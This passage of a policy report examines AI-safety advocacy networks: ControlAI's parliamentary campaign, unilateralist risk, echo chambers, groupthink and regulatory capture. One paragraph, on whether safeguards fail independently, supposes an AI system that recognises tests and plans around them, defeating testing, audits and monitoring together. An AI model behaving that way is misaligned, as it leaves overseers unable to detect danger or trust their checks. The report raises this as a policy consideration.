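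ControlAI's best argument is that private advisers can only get measures that officials already find acceptable, and these may not be enough. The group wants countries to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to enforce the ban through inspections and sanctions. An adviser could not get such a policy adopted quietly. Governments would have to make large sacrifices for years, and ControlAI thinks they will do so only if lawmakers and voters understand the danger. So it asks lawmakers to take a public position, which their colleagues can see and their constituents can hold them to.

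Public pressure can make private advice easier to give. CeSIA commissioned a French poll in which supporters of limits on dangerous AI outnumbered opponents nine to one. Its staff could then tell a cabinet adviser that supporting such limits carried little political risk. A colleague of the co-founder suggested that outside pressure may have made much of the insiders' success possible, and the co-founder partly agreed. A member of the European Parliament told the campaign group PauseAI that she agreed with it but could not act without public support.

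Pressure can also end a private conversation. An official who sees a visitor's allies calling the government reckless may suspect the visitor helped plan the attack, or will pass on what the two of them discuss. The visitor can reduce this risk by saying openly who their allies are and where they disagree. Insiders and outsiders can use different words, but their factual claims need to match. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the British Parliament, warns that politicians will notice if a group changes its message to please different parties.

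### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff emailed lawmakers, met those who agreed and asked them to sign a short statement. Signatories note that leading scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, but do not ask for a ban.

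By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to lawmakers and 14 to their staff. About 42 per cent were for members of the House of Commons and 35 per cent for members of the Lords. Most of the rest were for legislators in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. By March ControlAI, with fewer than 15 staff, had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works, as well as more than 90 offices in the US Congress.

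About half of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefed went on to support the statement. The most detailed count comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They report 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures. Only about three ControlAI staff worked on briefing British politicians.

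García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest to get because nobody wanted to take a position alone. Numbers then rose steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and growth sped up. This could help solve the free-rider problem, since joining becomes less risky as more people join. If ControlAI had briefed about 150 British lawmakers and half had signed, that would account for about 75 of the 125 signatures, so the other 50 or so lawmakers must have signed without a briefing.

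The published totals don't show growth speeding up in 2026. The campaign gained at least 110 supporters in its first 14 months or so, or about eight a month. It then added at most 15 by early May, or about five a month. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125 at the end of July. Growth may have slowed because the most willing lawmakers signed first, or because ControlAI's staff spent more of their time on legislation.

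Emails from voters seem to have won few signatures directly. Torchbearer estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British supporters produced between five and ten signatures. The emails may still have made it easier to get meetings, as García Martínez believes.

Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, according to government records cited in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. CeSIA's co-founder could reasonably say that this leaves companies giving ministers most of their private advice on AI. ControlAI could answer that a group with three people working on Parliament would struggle to compete for ministers' time, and that far fewer AI specialists seek meetings with backbenchers.

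After the statement, ControlAI sought a ban by drafting the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would make developing superintelligent AI a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law without government support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach.

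Seventy supporters is a lot for a proposal this drastic. But signing the earlier statement did not commit anyone to a ban, and it was mild enough for people who wanted different policies to sign it together. Some supporters have other priorities. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign with ControlAI, told Ahmed that success for her would include major investment in British AI as well as official recognition of the threat.

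### When one member acts alone

A member who acts without consulting the others can do more damage than one who does nothing. Suppose ten people who want a bill to succeed each have a copy of the confidential draft, and leaking it would hurt their cause. Nine think leaking it would be foolish, but the tenth believes a newspaper story would help and leaks it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If each person has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, each gets it right with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, all *N* people get it right with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step is therefore:

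1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 10 people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent. With 20 people it is 88 per cent. This can happen without anyone being selfish or reckless, because the person who most overestimates the benefits of acting decides for the whole group.

The opposite can happen when every member has a veto. If ten people must all approve a joint letter that would help, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 65 per cent chance that someone will block it. Every senator had this kind of veto when Senator Warner asked for unanimous consent. Senator Cruz, however, had objections to the bill itself and may not have been mistaken about what he wanted.

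The same arithmetic shows how different rules would work for the ten people:

| Who has to approve a step | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that a good step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 65% | Almost none |
| Any two people | 26% | Almost none |
| At least six people | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten people | Almost none | 65% |

Requiring one colleague's agreement removes more than half of the risk. A majority vote removes far more in the table, but the figures assume that people make mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same faulty memo, they may all be wrong together, and the chance of a harmful step is then 10 per cent under every rule.

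Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone should first share their information and reasons. If they still disagree, they can hold a majority vote and accept the result. Someone who cannot consult the others can imagine how the group would vote, or act only if the expected benefit is large. American microbiologists acted collectively in 1974 by pausing some research on combining DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines.

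Most people seem to need encouragement to hold back from acting alone. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants generally acted alone too often because they did not allow enough for what others might know. Fear of taking all the blame for a bad result reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

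Deferring to the majority can also protect a bad policy. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that following their principle throughout history might not have made the world better, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that an imagined vote on Ellsberg's leak could include members of the public.

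Who should vote depends on whom the decision affects. Members of a network are well placed to judge whether a newspaper story will anger a senator they all rely on, but not whether the public should learn about their own misconduct, since they have the most to lose from disclosure.

### Choosing a common request

Most of the AI bills before Congress in November 2026 made fairly modest demands, such as reporting incidents or publishing safety plans. The exception was a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September to ban superintelligence and pause some advanced AI development. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office describes a federal agency that would remove dangerous capabilities from AI systems and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the rules would face the "corporate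 death penalty".

A modest measure is easier to pass and harder to attack, and it can take effect sooner. But legislators who pass a reporting rule may feel that they have dealt with AI, and a report filed after a catastrophe does not prevent it. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning.

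CeSIA's co-founder traces part of this disagreement to the technical question of whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose a country requires five safeguards, such as testing, audits and monitoring, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous system. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But an AI system that could recognise tests and plan around them might defeat all five at once, and the chance could then be close to 20 per cent. Someone who expects mostly independent failures therefore has good reason to ask for one modest safeguard after another, while someone who expects a single capability to defeat them all has more reason to ask for a ban.

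In a poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the pollsters offered standards as an alternative. The institute is an advocacy group, and answers depend on how a pollster describes the choices, but the drop suggests that some supporters of a ban would accept less. Allies who campaign for standards may therefore take support away from those campaigning for a ban.

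Groups that disagree on their final aims can sometimes cooperate on a narrower measure. ControlAI supports a bill by Representatives Lieu and Moran that would require ways to shut down dangerous AI systems. More moderate groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, also support it, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* from Rep. Lieu's office. In Britain, ControlAI helped Sobel draft an amendment that would let a minister order a data centre or AI system to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it in March 2026.

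ControlAI supports some restrictions on AI but refuses to support a moratorium on data centres, because it thinks this would not address the risk of extinction. García Martínez advises campaigners to decide which parts of a proposal are essential and which they can give up. Allies would save time by listing these before they negotiate, since one group may be willing to give up something another considers essential.

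Early advice about what will be acceptable can be wrong, and a group that follows it after a few discouraging meetings won't find out. When ControlAI first showed its statement to lawmakers and their staff, they told the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 people eventually did.

### When radical allies help or hurt

A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme aims or methods than the rest. It might make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look dangerous. Researchers have found it hard to tell which happens, partly because groups may turn to radical methods in response to a moderate group's success.

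Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, the first about animal rights and the second about climate change. They randomly assigned participants to read about an activist group with a moderate or radical aim and moderate or radical tactics. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. In the climate experiment, radical tactics included damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars, while moderate tactics included peaceful marches.

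| Attitude to the second, moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate experiment | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate experiment | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in both, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about one-seventh of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. The radical groups themselves lost support, but participants did not become less supportive of the wider cause.

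A radical aim had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Campaigners for a superintelligence ban often combine a radical aim with conventional methods, such as meetings and letters, so the experiments give little reason to think that the Sanders–Casar bill makes incident reporting more popular with the public. The bill might still affect legislators, whom the researchers did not study. A company that feared a ban might accept a reporting rule to prevent one, but only if it thought the ban could pass.

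The experiments may also have favoured a positive result. Participants read about the moderate group immediately after the radical one, which made the contrast obvious, and nobody tried to persuade them that the two were working together. Simpson and colleagues expect the effect to weaken or even reverse if opponents convince people that the groups are linked. An AI company that opposed a reporting law could try this by telling legislators that the law's supporters really want a ban. The charge would be hard to answer if some supporters did want a ban and had kept quiet about it.

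Evidence from real protests is mixed. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent in British surveys taken before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more, but the surveys also showed signs of polarisation. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that the protesters did not turn the public or policymakers against cutting emissions to net zero. Their effect on support for the climate movement and on how harshly the state treated protesters was less clear.

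## How closed policy communities come to misjudge, and how to check for it

People who have campaigned together for years can agree on a position in an afternoon because they use the same terms and know whose figures to trust. But if they hear mainly from one another, they can also come to share a mistake, and each will find that everyone they respect agrees with it.

An insular policy community is a policy network whose members hear mainly from one another and share funders, training or assumptions. Its members can be honest and clever and still misjudge a question together.

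### What closeness helps with

If a committee lawyer asks at noon for new wording by five o'clock, a researcher who needs to know how companies test their models can phone a colleague of ten years and use the answer straight away. A stranger's answer would need checking. *Shifting echo chambers in US climate policy networks* (Jasny, Dewey and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research suggesting that closed triangles, in which three people are all in contact, promote trust. One likely reason is that anyone who misleads one member will soon hear about it from the other.

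Close ties can also help an unfamiliar idea spread. Some people accept a surprising claim only after hearing it from two or more contacts. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews models of this process, in which the claim spreads faster where people's contacts know one another.

Trust and repetition also help false claims spread. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes research on published claims about how drugs interact with genes. Some claims came from centralised communities, in which a few scientists collaborated on several of the papers. These scientists were much more likely to use the same methods, draw on the same literature and agree with their own earlier work. Their claims were also much less likely to hold up when others repeated the experiments. The scientists chose their own collaborators, so community structure may not explain the whole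 difference.

### What twenty advisers are worth

Suppose an official asks 20 advisers how many serious AI incidents companies will report each year under a new law. If their errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and averaging them will cancel out much of the error. If all 20 rely on the same faulty report, the average will contain that report's error.

Let σ² be the variance of one adviser's error, which is a measure of how large the error tends to be. Let *r* be the correlation between any two advisers' errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average of *n* advisers then has an error variance of:

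σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

The average of *m* independent advisers has an error variance of σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent advisers the group is worth:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty advisers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 5 advisers are worth | 20 advisers are worth | 100 advisers are worth |
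|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However many advisers the official adds, the group never provides more information than 1 ÷ *r* independent advisers would, which is two when *r* is 0.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the same general conclusion in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, finding that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

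A twenty-first adviser from the same group would add almost nothing. An equally accurate outsider with independent errors could raise the value of the advice from the equivalent of 1.9 independent advisers to 2.9, but only if the official gave the outsider's estimate about a third of the total weight. If the outsider counts as one voice among 21, the value rises only to 2.1. A network that invites one critic to a large meeting and then takes a vote therefore loses most of what the critic could contribute.

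The formula assumes that all advisers are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. Nobody knows *r* in advance or can infer it from agreement alone. If twenty engineers each test a bridge separately and agree that it is unsafe, their errors could still be almost independent.

### The Zollman effect

If shared information can mislead a whole group at once, the group might sometimes do better by sharing less. Zollman illustrates this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They already understand the old treatment, so only work on the new one can show which is better. Each researcher works on whichever treatment they think is more likely to be better.

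At first C and D favour the new treatment, and A and B the old. The new treatment really is better, but C and D each get a mildly discouraging result, which is one and a half times as likely if the new treatment is worse. The table shows how confident each researcher is in the new treatment:

| Researcher | Before the results | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
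| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If they share their results, all four fall below 50 per cent and give up on the better treatment. They won't find out that they were wrong, because nobody is testing it any more. If they keep their results to themselves, D continues testing it and may get a better result next time. Two discouraging results in a row are not especially unlucky, since they happen 16 per cent of the time.

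Zollman then simulated groups connected in different ways, each 10,000 times. People who shared results only with a neighbour on either side reached the right answer more often than people who shared with everyone, but took much longer. Among all possible networks of six people, four of the five most reliable had so few ties that removing any one tie would have split the group in two. The five fastest had all or nearly all the possible ties.

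A law that no state tries produces no evidence about whether it works. If several states are considering a reporting rule and all drop it after one disappointing year elsewhere, a good rule may disappear.

#### Limits of the model

In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested larger differences between the options, bigger groups and more data in each round. Having fewer ties helped only when the group was small, the data were scarce and the options were nearly equal. Otherwise, groups with many ties and groups with few both usually found the right answer, but those with few took longer. The 2016 preprint by Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called cutting contact "a robustly poor recommendation".

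Zollman now writes that no simple rule determines whether more ties help. Several laboratory experiments have found that limiting information can improve a group's answer to a hard problem by keeping more options under consideration. But a group can also keep options open by asking some members to keep investigating an unpopular one while everyone still shares their results. This seems safer for a policy network, whose members could easily use "independence" as an excuse for ignoring bad news.

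### Hearing conclusions without the evidence

The people in these simulations exchange data, but members of policy networks often share only their conclusions, for example by signing a letter. Sharing only conclusions can mislead a group even if everyone in it reasons well.

Zollman gives the example of a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three and then announces which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people say "red", and you are fourth and draw two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so your two draws together contain either three of each colour or four reds and two blues. That already gives you reason to say "red". The second person may have reasoned the same way after drawing mostly blue, and the third would have said "red" whatever they drew. So you say "red", and so does everyone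 after you.

A hundred people could agree based on only one or two pieces of evidence. The same could happen with an open letter if the later signatories join mainly because they respect the earlier ones.

Pressure to conform makes stated opinions even less informative. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Mohseni and Williams, 2018) models people who share opinions instead of evidence. Those with few contacts are more likely to say what they think. Stated opinions are least informative in a star-shaped network, where everyone is connected to one central person. A policy network that relies on one popular broker with high betweenness might have the same problem.

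### Measuring echo chambers

*An empirical examination of echo chambers in US climate policy networks*, by Jasny, Waggle and Fisher, gives a testable definition of "echo chamber", a term people use loosely, often for any group they disagree with. The "echo" is information that passes between two participants who hold the same view. The "chamber" is a structure in which information from one source reaches someone both directly and through a third participant. The smallest echo chamber therefore has three members who agree: A informs B and C, and B also informs C. C may think that two sources have confirmed a claim when B got it from A.

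Jasny and her colleagues surveyed leading participants in American climate policy in 2010, while Congress was considering a major climate bill. The 64 respondents included congressional offices, businesses, campaign groups and scientists. Respondents named their sources of expert scientific information and rated three statements on a five-point scale. The researchers then used a statistical model to test whether echo chambers were more common than expected from other features of the network, such as the popularity of certain sources.

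A tie that completed one more echo chamber had about 32 per cent higher odds of existing, but only for the statement that all countries should make a binding commitment to cut emissions. There was no such pattern for views on emissions trading or on whether human activity was an important cause of climate change.

The echo chambers had shifted by 2016, when a second survey had 49 participants. Jasny and colleagues found 396 around the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's programme to limit emissions from power plants, and 206 around a binding international commitment. Only 19 participants answered both surveys, and among them one of the 14 earlier echo chambers survived unchanged. A network that checks itself for closed thinking would therefore need to repeat the check when the main dispute changes.

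Each survey was taken at a single point in time, so neither can show whether talking led people to agree or whether they chose to talk to people they already agreed with. Only about one in five of the congressional offices that the researchers approached in 2016 took part. The view shared in an echo chamber can also be correct, since participants who accepted the scientific consensus on climate change could form one as easily as those who rejected it.

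### Different evidence for each party

Groups on opposite sides can also read different research. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined about 49,000 documents from congressional committees and 191,000 from 121 think tanks aligned with the left or right. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the scientific papers cited in these documents were cited by both sides.

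That figure makes the divide look wider than it is, because a paper that only one document cites cannot appear on both sides. Furnas and colleagues therefore calculated how much overlap to expect if party made no difference, and repeated the comparison for papers with at least two citations:

| Papers counted | Cited by both sides | Expected if party made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 5–6% | 12–13% |
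| At least two citations, Congress | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| At least two citations, think tanks | 20.5% | 50.6% |

The overlap is still at most about half of what chance would produce. Different priorities explain some of this, but the gap remained when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair about the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited research on who gains and loses income, while a right-leaning one cited almost only research on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents.

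The divide seems especially wide in computer science. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that papers in that field attracted citations from both sides only 20 to 25 per cent as often as chance would predict. Papers cited by both sides tended to be older and less likely to be preprints. AI policy relies heavily on recent preprints, so rival networks may have had little time to absorb the same research.

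Citations do not show what people have read or believe. A think tank may know the other side's papers but leave them out because they weaken its case. Even so, an aide who consults only friendly think tanks could hear the same selection of research from five organisations and mistake it for the whole field.

### Groupthink and its critics

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis introduced the best-known explanation of such failures, "groupthink", in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. His main example was President Kennedy's decision to back the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Janis argued that Kennedy's advisers kept their doubts to themselves, took silence for consent and pressed dissenters to conform.

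Later research supported only part of the theory. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams proposed more solutions if their leader encouraged discussion, but how well the members knew one another made no difference. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared historical accounts of Janis's cases and others, and found that faulty procedures predicted groupthink but close friendship and outside stress did not. Critics also pointed out that Janis had chosen famous failures and looked back for symptoms of groupthink, though groups that decide well may show the same symptoms.

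If these doubts are right and friendship is not the main problem, a network's members can stay friends and instead change how they make decisions, for instance by having the most senior person speak last.

#### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March but found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme.

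The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which investigated the failure, reported in July 2004 that the agencies had suffered from a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active weapons programmes. In what the committee called "group think", analysts treated ambiguous evidence as proof and played down evidence against the presumption. The agencies had formal ways to challenge assumptions, such as "red teams" that argue the opposing case, but had not used them.

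A separate presidential commission reported in 2005 that one of the agencies' main claims, that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whose story turned out to be false. A second source had appeared to support the story. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that this source was making things up, but the agencies still used his reports that October.

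The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that "groupthink" may be the wrong name for this failure. Janis had described small groups that met face to face, whereas these analysts worked in several large agencies. Some also dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Jervis thought that the agencies' conclusion was reasonable given what Iraq had done before, and that better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have changed their minds.

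The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but it had no authority to examine how the government used those conclusions. Shared assumptions therefore help explain the intelligence failure but cannot fully explain the decision to go to war.

### The culture of AI safety

Ahmed and colleagues, whose 2024 study described AI safety as an epistemic community, looked at how its members produce and spread knowledge. They concentrated on four activities:

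- online forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

They argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might first read about catastrophic risk on a forum, then get career advice there, enter a prize competition and take a research job. At each stage, people who already accept the basic argument could help decide what counts as good work. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

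The study describes how a shared error could persist, but does not show that the community has made one. Similar pressures can exist elsewhere. For example, an investor who opposes AI regulation may hear mainly from founders of companies in their portfolio, who have strong reason to agree.

AI safety has many of its roots in effective altruism, and a 2024 survey gives a rough idea of who belongs to that movement. About 70 per cent of members leaned left, 68.8 per cent were male and 75 per cent were white (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Their average age was 32.4, which suggests that few had spent decades in government.

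These figures cover the whole movement, including people who work on global poverty or animal welfare, and many AI safety researchers do not belong to it. Demographic variety also differs from variety of opinion, and Zollman notes that their relationship is complicated. A group of young men could disagree more fiercely about AI than a more mixed group whose members had all taken the same course.

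### When agreement reflects evidence

Members of a close-knit community can reply that they agree because the evidence is good. Doctors agree that smoking causes cancer, for example, and including a few who disagree would not make them more credible. Similarly, people who have studied AI closely may worry about it for reasons that outsiders have not yet examined.

Some of the agreement within a policy community comes from selection. People who already fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to work on preventing one, just as people who expect AI to bring great wealth are more likely to invest in it. Either group may be right, but its size is weak evidence for its view.

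A few questions can help to separate evidence from social influence:

| Question | Points to evidence | Points to social influence |
|---|---|---|
| When did members form the view? | Before they met, from different data | After they joined |
| What do they do when a prediction fails? | Lower their confidence | Explain the failure away |
| Do outsiders who examine the same evidence agree? | Mostly | Rarely, unless they join |
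| Can members state the best opposing argument? | Yes, in terms its supporters accept | Only in a weak form |

None of these is conclusive. For example, a student may learn a true theory only after joining, and some failed predictions really are bad luck.

Outsiders can also misjudge a community's subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Their estimates did not converge after months of discussion. On a shorter-term question, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July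 2025, so both groups had been much too doubtful, the superforecasters more so. This result does not show which group is right about extinction, but it is a reason not to assume that outsiders judge a community's subject better than its members do.

### Checks a network can run

**Tracing claims to independent sources.** Readers can test the claim that matters most to a network's proposal by following every citation back to the original data. Suppose a briefing cites eight reports that companies hide incidents. If five repeat one survey, two quote the same former employee and one contains new interviews, the claim has three sources. Readers can also check whether anyone has corrected or withdrawn those sources. In a model that Zollman describes, corrections spread less widely than the original mistake because only people who heard the mistake pass them on.

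A policy group can check its judgement by recording forecasts. Before a discussion, each member privately writes down the probability of something they will be able to check, such as a committee passing a bill by June. This stops members from copying whoever speaks first. To score a forecast, the group can count the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the probability, and square the difference. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the bill passes and 0.64 if it fails, while someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

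After 20 or 30 forecasts, the group can see whether its members tend to be wrong in the same direction. It can also compare its scores with those of a few outsiders who answered the same questions. But a good record of forecasting committee votes is weak evidence that someone is right about events decades away.

**The network should pay an opponent** who really disagrees with the proposal to write the best case against it, and agree the fee in advance so that it does not depend on the conclusion. In a 2001 study, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. The network should send the opponent its evidence as well as its conclusions, reply in writing and record anything it changed as a result. If it has changed nothing after hearing from three different opponents, either the proposal is unusually good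 or the network is ignoring their criticism.

A network can check how much of its advice comes from outside by asking each member to name the last five people they consulted on the issue. If ten members give 50 names and 40 of those are people in the network, only a fifth of the advice comes from outside. The network should also note how many of the outsiders disagree with it, and how often the same name appears. Zollman cites two experiments in which group estimates leaned towards the first guesses of the best-connected people, who may not be the best informed. If eight of the ten members consulted the same former official, the network could ask that person to hold back until the others have written down their views.

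## Capture, hidden ties and political backlash

A network can check its evidence carefully and still have too much influence. Officials may not know who pays its members, or its advice may serve a funder at the public's expense. In 2026, academics made this charge against AI companies, and critics of the AI safety movement made it against safety groups.

Influence through connections is not improper in itself. Officials have to learn about AI from somebody, and many of the people who understand it work for companies that a new law would bind. Such influence is easiest to defend when the official knows who pays the adviser, could ignore the advice without losing a donation or a future job, and is willing to explain the decision in public. Opponents also need to hear about the advice in time to answer it. What the researcher told an aide over coffee about a gap in an incident-reporting clause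 could meet the first three conditions but not the last, because a company that disliked the change might not have heard of it until the lawyer had rewritten the text. A committee can fix this by publishing the new wording and taking comments before it votes.

### Regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, such as licensing rules that keep out competitors. Researchers now also use the term regulatory capture when an industry gets rules that are too weak, or avoids rules altogether. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy as capture only if it both goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers.

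The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the business historian David Moss define capture more strictly. Their definition, which Wallach quotes in a review of their book, requires that the industry intended the result and that regulation moved in its favour "consistently or repeatedly", so one favourable clause would not be enough.

Both definitions depend on knowing what the public interest is. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested 14 goals for AI regulation, some of which conflict. In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Carpenter suggests comparing an agency's actions with the purpose of the laws Congress gave it to enforce. This works reasonably well for an agency with a clear legal mission, such as approving safe medicines, but it helps much less with advanced AI in the United States, because Congress has not yet set a purpose for regulating it.

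Carpenter has also warned that much research on capture rests on weak evidence, such as a rule matching what the industry wanted. For example, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, and the governor signed it. This could reflect capture, but the senator who wrote the bill and the governor's advisers may have wanted the same provisions for their own reasons. The company may have given them accurate, useful information about how developers work. Its interests and the public's may have coincided, or it may have endorsed a bill it expected to pass anyway. To choose between these explanations, an investigator could compare successive drafts with the company's requests and ask which changes the sponsors had resisted.

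*Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is more likely in AI because the technology changes rapidly, companies know more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. It warns that lawmakers who rush to protect people from AI may expose them to capture instead. Waiting also risks capture, because companies' voluntary practices can become the starting point for later laws, as some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared.

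Keeping officials away from the industry would leave them knowing even less about it. The CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative?* reports that most of the people consulted thought regular contact was vital to effective regulation and believed the media had exaggerated capture. They included general counsels and chief risk officers, who have their own reasons for wanting good relations with regulators, but the need for regular contact is hard to dispute.

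### Cultural capture

James Kwak, a law professor, wanted to explain why American regulators had been so accommodating to banks before the financial crisis of 2008. Kwak argued that officials can adopt an industry's views without any bribe or job offer, and called this "cultural capture". ProMarket sets out three ways it can happen:

- **Identity.** Officials are more likely to accept a position from people they see as part of their own group.
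- **Status.** They defer to people they regard as socially, financially or intellectually superior.
- **Relationships.** They are more easily persuaded by people they know socially.

For example, an official who used to write software might feel that an AI company's engineers are simply right, and trust them more than a trade union's lawyer even when the lawyer has better evidence.

Of these three, status came up most often in Wei and colleagues' interviews, with experts raising it in seven of the 17. One said that politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". None of the experts suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry as Kwak thought they had with finance.

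Cultural capture is difficult to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, said the hard part was telling it apart from "plain old ideology". An official who opposes AI regulation may have absorbed that view from friends in the industry, or may have held it since university. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than enough possible causes, and that data is hard to find on matters such as how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

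Researchers have since made some progress. *Cultural capture among regulators* reviewed 39 works, found seven descriptions of cultural capture, and proposed 33 kinds of behaviour for researchers to look for. Some direct evidence comes from two Dutch financial supervisors, where staff who had worked in the industry identified with it more strongly, and those who identified with it did their supervisory work less well. A strong professional identity as a supervisor reduced the effect.

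Capture usually refers to influence by an industry, but AI safety researchers can also influence officials through identity, status and friendship. For example, an aide who admires a famous scientist may question the scientist's proposals too little, whoever employs the scientist.

### Two studies of the AI industry's influence

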